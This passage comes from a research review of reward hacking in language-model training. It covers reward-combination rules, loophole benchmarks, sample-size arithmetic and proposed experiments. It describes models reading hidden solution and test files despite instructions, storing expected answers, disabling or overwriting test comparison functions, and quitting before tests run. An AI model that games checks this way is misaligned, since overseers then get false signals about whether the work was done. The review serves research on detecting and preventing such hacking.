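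CALIF relies on the original model already answering the request well. An unusually good answer could fall outside the bounds because the original model would rarely have written it. This is acceptable for teaching a capable chat model to follow formatting rules, but it would be a bigger problem for reasoning models, whose training is supposed to produce solutions the original model rarely finds.

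### Sums, gates and vetoes

How developers combine the signals can matter as much as the signals themselves. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, used a weighted sum to train models on multiple-choice medical questions. The models were supposed to reason in one section and answer in another, but some stated the answer without reasoning or put their reasoning in the wrong place. The reward was

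1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × answer leak − 0.3 × wrong structure.

The leak penalty depends on how closely the reasoning resembles phrases like "the correct answer is". The penalties cut the hacking rate of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from 23 to 5 percent on familiar questions and from 45 to 20 percent on a different test. For a Llama model of similar size, the rate fell from 11 to 6 percent on familiar questions but rose from 32 to 36 percent on the other test. Each test had only 200 questions, so the Llama differences could be due to chance. The researchers measured hacking with the same detectors that set the penalties, so a model that learned to leak answers with different wording would have been scored as honest.

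Even when the detector works, the summed score still rewards the hack. A response with no real reasoning and a leak score of 0.8 can receive 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 if its answer is correct, while careful reasoning that ends in a wrong answer receives 0.

A gate gives one reward only if another check passes, as with Guo and colleagues' intent check. A veto, such as CALIF's rule against overly predictable text, cancels a response's entire reward if the response has a particular fault.

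The eight date-reading attempts from the first section, one of which was a lookup table of test answers, show the difference. An accurate judge gives every honest attempt an intent score of 1 and the lookup table a score of 0. The sum is the test result plus half the intent score. The gate rewards passing the tests only if the intent score is 1. The veto sets the sum to zero for any program that stores test answers. The advantage of each attempt is in brackets.

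| Attempts | Sum | Gate | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 working programs | 1.5 (+1.60) | 1 (+1.73) | 1.5 (+1.64) |
| 1 lookup table | 1.0 (+0.44) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.39) |
| 5 honest failures | 0.5 (−0.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.5 (−0.38) |

Under the sum, training still reinforces the lookup table even though the judge catches it, because passing the tests more than makes up for failing the intent check. The gate and the veto both discourage it. Developers could instead give intent more weight in the sum. A weight above about 0.71 would make the lookup table's advantage negative in this group, but an honest program that fails every test would then earn more than 40 percent as much as a working one.

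Under Pyatkin and colleagues' rule, the preference score counts only if the response satisfies the constraint, but a response that satisfies the constraint and fails the preference check still earns 0.5. In the group above, this would give the lookup table an advantage close to zero. If the task were so hard that no attempt succeeded honestly, the lookup table would have the highest reward in the group, and training would make it more common. A full gate, which gives zero to any response that fails either check, would be safer because every attempt would get zero and the model would learn nothing, but it wouldn't help the model solve the task.

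If the judge accepts the lookup table, none of these rules can correct the error. Under the gate, the lookup table would receive the full reward and an advantage of +1.29, the same as with no judge.

### More information and new targets

On balance, this evidence favors the engineering view, at least for gaps that developers can identify. The exact process reward improved explanations when the outcome reward no longer provided a training signal, and three different intent signals recovered most or all of the answer quality lost when training used only a verifier. These improvements came from adding information that the training had lacked.

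The structural view is right that adding a judgment to the reward gives the policy something new to exploit. Policies exploited a process reward model's bias toward certain styles, a reward for sufficient reasons and a bonus for likely text, none of which rewarded the outcome alone. In the original access-control experiments, the lenient process rewards left the model with lower true scores than the outcome-only reward did, although in one repeat the two did equal damage. This suggests that hacking comes mainly from errors the policy can exploit, whether the reward is based on outcomes or reasons.

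A process reward also scores only what the model writes. Arunkumar and colleagues measured whether the cited features settle the decision, but a model could cite the right features without using them to decide. A reward-seeking model would have good reason to write accurate explanations as long as it expected a grader to check them. Even a perfect process reward might therefore leave the disposition claim unresolved.

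Developers can compute exact process rewards only for narrow tasks like these. For other tasks, they have to choose whether a judge should err toward harshness or leniency, and Arunkumar and colleagues recommend harshness. A harsh judge wastes some good attempts, but it gives the policy less to exploit.

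## What experiments could separate the two views?

In ordinary training, the model, the tasks and the verifier all change together, so a fall in reward hacking could come from any of them. Researchers could separate the structural and engineering views by changing one of the three at a time, and six designs would help them do this.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Varied | Structural prediction | Engineering prediction |
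|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better verifiers | Model, tasks and amount of training | Share of wrong responses the verifier accepts | Hacking levels off while any errors remain | Hacking falls to nearly zero |
| More scale | Verifier and tasks | Amount of training or size of model | Hacking keeps rising | Hacking stays flat or falls if the verifier is good |
| Repeated repair | Starting model, tasks and search effort | Rounds of patching and retraining | New exploits appear as fast as before, or cost more to fix | Each round turns up fewer, at a steady cost |
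| Matched rewards | Accuracy of the reward | Outcome-only or hybrid reward | The outcome-only reward causes more hacking | Equally accurate rewards cause equal hacking |
| Error-free verifier | A verifier that accepts no wrong answers | Amount of outcome-based training | The model increasingly sides with the grader | No such change |
| Comparison of developers | The test | Developer and release date | Similar rates everywhere, with no lasting fall | Careful developers' rates fall and stay low |

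### Ways to count hacks

All six experiments need a reliable count of hacks. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record can't provide one, so researchers have to audit responses or build tests in which a program can recognize a hack.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (May 2026) tests models on 21 text-based games inside a simulated file system with planted loopholes. Depending on the game, the model can open a file containing the solution, exploit a bug in the game's source code, or read or edit its opponent's instructions. A program records any use of these loopholes, so nobody has to interpret the model's reasoning.

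In the main experiments, five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. Most of them hacked more as the games got harder. Forbidding hacking reduced it but didn't end it. Threatening to replace a model that lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models even hacked less when threatened. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again.

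*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the same method to 89 realistic programming tasks. It added to each task a folder called "admin" that contained the reference solution and the tests, along with a note not to explore the folder. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model opened or otherwise used these files.

| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
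|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 44.9 | 47.7 |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 52.3 |
| Don't access solution or test files | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Don't read the admin folder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 16.3 |

Developers rarely know in advance which loophole a model will find, so the general warning in the second row is the most realistic instruction. It roughly halved hacking in four of the models. Gemini's rate went up, but the increase could be due to chance because there were fewer than 90 runs per condition.

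These counts are lower bounds because they leave out any hack that the researchers didn't plant. They also group very different behaviors together. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user, and offered to start again without them. In another, GLM-5.2 reasoned that an instruction not to read the files didn't forbid running them.

ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a model can pass only by hacking. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on it, the models hacked 78 to 100 percent of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of coding agents, the same models hacked at most 2 percent of the time. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on the Terminal Bench tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench.

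A model's hacking rate depends on the test, so an experiment has to use the same test in every condition. The starting rate on that test also has to be low enough to show an increase or high enough to show a decrease. ImpossibleBench could hardly detect an increase in models that already hack nearly every task, and EvilGenie could hardly detect a decrease because models rarely hack on it.

### How many runs a test needs

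Suppose a developer says that a fix has cut hacking from 2 percent of runs to 1 percent. The usual formula for the number of runs needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hacking rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs per condition.

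| Hacking rates compared | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Small tests can't settle claims about low hacking rates. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison used 475 runs per model, which would detect a real difference between rates of 1 and 2 percent only about a quarter of the time. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* used ten runs for each combination of game, model and difficulty. With ten runs, a model that hacks 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of showing no hacks. After n runs without a hack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs without a hack.

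The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are correlated. If each task is run m times and results on the same task have a correlation of r, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 92 runs on each of 25 tasks and a correlation of only 0.1, 2,300 runs give about as much information as 230 independent ones. Comparing two models on the same tasks recovers some of this loss, but adding new tasks helps more than repeating old ones. Money is a smaller obstacle, since Roth and colleagues paid about $2,500 for 2,225 runs, and at that price the 4,600 runs for a full comparison would cost around $5,200.

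Training experiments need repeated training runs. Ten thousand attempts by one trained model measure that model's hacking rate precisely, but they can't show whether training it again would give the same result. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs with 33 recipes, in which hacking took over at different times even when the recipe was the same. In one condition of *Wrong the Same Way*, ten repeats ended with hack fractions ranging from 0.02 to 0.56. A difference between two single runs could therefore easily be due to chance rather than to the change being tested.

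### Better verifiers

Researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks, with verifiers that accept, say, 20, 10, 5, 1 and 0 percent of wrong responses. The share of responses that exploit the verifier has to be zero at the last setting, so the useful result is how that share changes as the error rate falls. If it falls in proportion to the errors, each improvement to a verifier is worth making. If it stays high until the last loophole closes, because a model needs only one, a nearly perfect verifier is not much better than a mediocre one.

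The main difficulty is that verifiers with the same error rate can have very different effects. *Wrong the Same Way* trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. After training, hacks made up an average of 2.5 percent of accepted answers when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and 16 percent when all 64 had the same one. Because the problems share the model's parameters, rejecting an answer on one problem makes it less likely on the others, and accepting it makes it more likely. Two repairs to the verifier that removed the same number of errors left the model's true accuracy as much as 38 points apart.

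Researchers would therefore need several versions of each step, some that remove mistakes shared by many tasks and others that remove mistakes found in only one.

The best existing experiments compare only two verifiers each, too few to show how the effect changes as verifiers improve. They also suggest opposite answers about how much a better verifier matters. Helff and colleagues eliminated a growing gap in their train puzzles by closing one blind spot in the verifier, while Zhang used a far larger test suite and found almost no difference on new tasks. Zhang's result is unusually trustworthy for its scale because Zhang fixed the analysis before the data existed and the result held up in two other model families.

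### More training or a larger model

Researchers can also keep the verifier the same and train for longer or use larger models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* did this with its weaker medical judge and Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. Hacking therefore grew with training, as the scaling claim predicts, but it didn't grow faster in the larger models, which gave better answers overall.

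Giving a trained model more time to think is another kind of scaling. Helff and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts on their puzzles at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The model's parameters were the same each time, so differences in training can't explain the increase.

Difficulty is a confound when the models differ in size, since a larger model can solve more of the tasks without hacking. One remedy is to run the experiment twice, once with identical tasks and once with tasks that each model initially solves equally often. The training recipe matters too, since Deng and colleagues found that hacking became dominant sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem and when the problems went from easy to hard. Hacking didn't necessarily become dominant first in the models that hacked more before training.

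A training run may also show no hacking only because it was too short. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that could help with this problem. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted when half of a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts would be hacks. The predicted median was off by 11 percent on average, compared with 24 percent for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. They also used the simulator to choose an order of problems that nearly doubled the training time before hacking took over. That delay is useful in practice, but the new order did not prevent the hacking.

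The runs behind the simulator took about 28 GPU-hours each, so academic groups can afford this experiment with small models. Only large AI companies could do it at the scale that the structural view is mostly about.

### An error-free verifier

Researchers could test the disposition claim by training a model with a verifier that makes no mistakes, then giving it tasks with planted loopholes or changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If longer training made the model exploit more loopholes or more often favor what it believes the grader rewards, flawed verifiers couldn't be the cause.

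It is hard to establish that a verifier has no errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study that tests verifiers on generated wrong answers, notes that a measured error rate of zero covers only the answers it generated. The safest tasks are ones where a program can check every case, such as the access-control policies that Arunkumar and colleagues used. The instructions must also be complete, or the model can still earn reward by guessing what the grader checks. The examples used before reinforcement learning must be free of hacks, since Khalifa and colleagues found that hacks in about 1 percent of examples were enough to start serious hacking later.

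Skill is another confound. A model with more training may exploit more planted loopholes just because it is better at finding them. Researchers could check this by asking each model to find the loopholes. If every model can find them, but only the heavily trained ones use them unasked, the difference is in disposition.

The closest result so far is from Højmark and colleagues, who found that o3 increasingly sided with the grader during training, but nobody has shown that the graders in that run were free of errors. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides part of the setup for a better test. It trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could get past by storing the expected answers or by ending the program before the tests ran. As a control, it trained other copies of the model with every known loophole patched. Measuring how far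 both sets of models side with the grader would help separate the effect of hacking from that of reinforcement learning itself.

### A comparison of developers

Companies adopt different fixes at different times, which creates a natural experiment. If the rate of cheating on a fixed test keeps falling for one company's models but not for its rivals', careful engineering is probably part of the reason.

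*Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested 12 models, including several from OpenAI. Averaged over the four kinds of loophole, the hacking rate was 16.0 percent for o3, 23.3 percent for the later GPT-5 Codex and 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4. From o3 to GPT-5.4, the rate of reading the hidden solution fell from 29.1 percent to zero, while the rate of exploiting bugs fell only from 35 to 28 percent. The first change is too large to be chance, but the second could easily be, since each model had only about 25 sessions with the bugs. OpenAI may have nearly eliminated reading hidden solutions while making little progress on exploiting bugs.

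Outsiders can't tell which of a company's changes caused an improvement, or whether newer models are just better at recognizing a test. The same problem applies to the wide differences between developers in other tests.

The comparison would be much stronger if companies published the dates of major changes, such as Anthropic's month-long repair of its training environments. Outsiders could then measure the difference in reward hacking between models from before and after each change, and subtract the difference over the same period at companies that had made no such repair. The test tasks would have to stay secret, and the testers would have to run old and new models side by side.

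### Repeated repair

The main practical disagreement is whether developers can remove hacks faster than models find them. To measure this, researchers could train a model, audit its accepted responses, list the distinct exploits and patch them. They would then retrain from the same starting point and search again with the same effort. For each round they would record the number of new exploits, the work needed to fix each one, and the number of honest solutions the patches blocked.

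Two teams have patched verifiers without retraining a model. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses three AI agents in turn. One tries to pass a task's verifier without doing the task, another patches the flaw, and a third checks that a legitimate solution still passes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) improves the method and applies it to 102 Terminal Bench tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, then attacked the patched verifiers.

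| State of the verifiers | Attacks that succeed without seeing the verifier's code | Attacks that succeed after seeing it | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Moved out of the agent's reach | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

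Each side can find support in these figures. The patches cut blind attacks by more than four-fifths and blocked hardly any honest work, but the gains slowed. For attackers who could see the code, the first two rounds each lowered the success rate by about 10 points, while the last five each lowered it by less than 1 point. Part of the slowdown may reflect the weaker model's limits, since work on a task stops once that model can't find another exploit.

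One task shows why a single round of attack and patching isn't enough. The task was to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. The fixer added new tests, and the attacker disabled the function that compared the results. When the fixer wrote its own comparison function, the attacker overwrote that too. Later attacks faked answers, skipped tests and quit early, and each led to another patch. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts against the final version, but three attempts are far too few to show that this version is secure.

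Repairing a verifier can also make it reject honest solutions. In Zhong and colleagues' work on programs for graphics chips, the verifier after five rounds blocked all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's blind attacks but also every honest solution. Relaxing it to accept honest solutions let 61 percent of those attacks through again. By round eight, a relaxed version blocked all 49 of these attacks and passed 98 percent of honest attempts. However, the team reused the same attacks in every round, so this shows only that those attacks had stopped working. The attacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the work ended after 14 rounds.

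Some verifier flaws may be impossible to patch. One Terminal Bench task requires overwriting a file several times so that nobody can recover it, but from inside the test system, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

Retraining matters because a policy may respond to a patch in ways that a separate attacker doesn't. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with three planted exploits. When they blocked some of the exploits, the model switched to the others. When they used the true reward instead, hacking fell to 3 percent, a figure that Zhang cites. But the model could still explain how to exploit the flawed reward, and hacking quickly returned when they restored it. The experiment is direct evidence that models substitute one exploit for another, but it can't show whether a model would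 run out of exploits, because the researchers chose how many to plant.

A full version would need naturally occurring flaws and several rounds of retraining. Zeng and colleagues leave applying their method to reinforcement learning for future work. Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a new exploit, since faking a program in two ways could count as one exploit or two. The audits would have to improve along with the model, because a falling count could mean that the remaining hacks are harder to spot.

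### Matched rewards

A hybrid reward usually contains more information than an outcome reward, so we would expect it to reduce hacking. To test whether outcome rewards themselves cause hacking, researchers would have to compare an outcome reward with an equally accurate hybrid reward.

One experiment would compare two rewards that have the same error rates, only one of which judges outcomes alone. For example, a large test suite might accept 5 percent of a model's wrong programs. A smaller suite might accept 20 percent, and a judge of the code's intent might then pass a quarter of those, so that together they also accept 5 percent. If both rewards reject equally many correct programs, researchers can train one copy of the model on each and audit the copies for hacking. More hacking with the large test suite would suggest that judging only outcomes is itself harmful. Equal hacking would suggest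 that the amount of hacking depends on the error rates rather than the kind of reward.

Matching the two rewards' error rates isn't enough, as the multiplication experiment showed. A similar proportion of each reward's errors should also recur across tasks, and researchers should repeat the comparison with several pairs of rewards. Partial credit is another confound, because a hybrid that rewards good steps in a failed attempt may help the model learn to succeed honestly, which would reduce hacking for a different reason. The two rewards won't stay matched as the policy changes, but that is part of the result, because the one whose errors increase faster is easier to exploit.

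Existing comparisons have not matched outcome and process rewards on selection error, which is how often a reward scores the worse of two explanations higher. Arunkumar and colleagues compared training on an outcome-only reward with training on an exact process reward, but the selection error was about half for the outcome-only reward and zero for the process reward. They nearly matched two flawed process rewards. One that ignored irrelevant reasons had a selection error of 0.132, and one that misread 15 percent of features had a selection error of 0.143. Measuring selection error in the same way could help researchers match an outcome reward with a hybrid.

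Helff and colleagues found that only models trained with RLVR took shortcuts on their puzzles, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral took none. This fits the idea that outcome rewards cause the shortcuts, but the two groups of models differ in many other ways, and the comparison includes no model known to have trained on an equally accurate hybrid.

### Results that should change minds

Repeatedly searching for exploits, fixing them and retraining the model would produce the result that either side would find hardest to explain away. Suppose that four equally thorough searches, with fixes and retraining between them, found 80, 45, 25 and 14 exploits, and that later fixes took no more effort and blocked no more honest work than earlier ones. Someone who thinks reward hacking can't be removed should then become much less confident, especially if the pattern held for a more capable model. Someone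 who thinks it can be engineered away should lose just as much confidence if the searches found 80, 78, 83 and 79, or if the fixes blocked more and more honest work.

Comparing outcome-only rewards with matched rewards of another kind would test whether outcome rewards in particular cause hacking, which repeatedly repairing a reward can't do. If the outcome-only reward caused clearly more hacking in several matched pairs, developers couldn't rely on making their verifiers more accurate and would have reason to change the kind of reward. If both rewards in each pair caused similar amounts of hacking, critics of outcome-based training would have to criticize imperfect rewards in general.

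The other four experiments would be less decisive. Testing better verifiers would do little to separate the views, because both sides already expect them to help. If hacking grows under a fixed verifier, an engineer can answer that real developers improve theirs, and if it doesn't grow, a structuralist can answer that the run was too short. Differences between developers have too many possible causes to be strong evidence for either view. An increase in reward-seeking under an error-free verifier would be strong evidence against the engineering view of disposition, but it wouldn't show that developers can't control the hacking itself.

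Even the repair experiment could end in an argument about what counts as an acceptable repair. The two sides should therefore agree on limits before it starts, such as the most a developer may spend per training task and the largest share of honest solutions a patch may reject.
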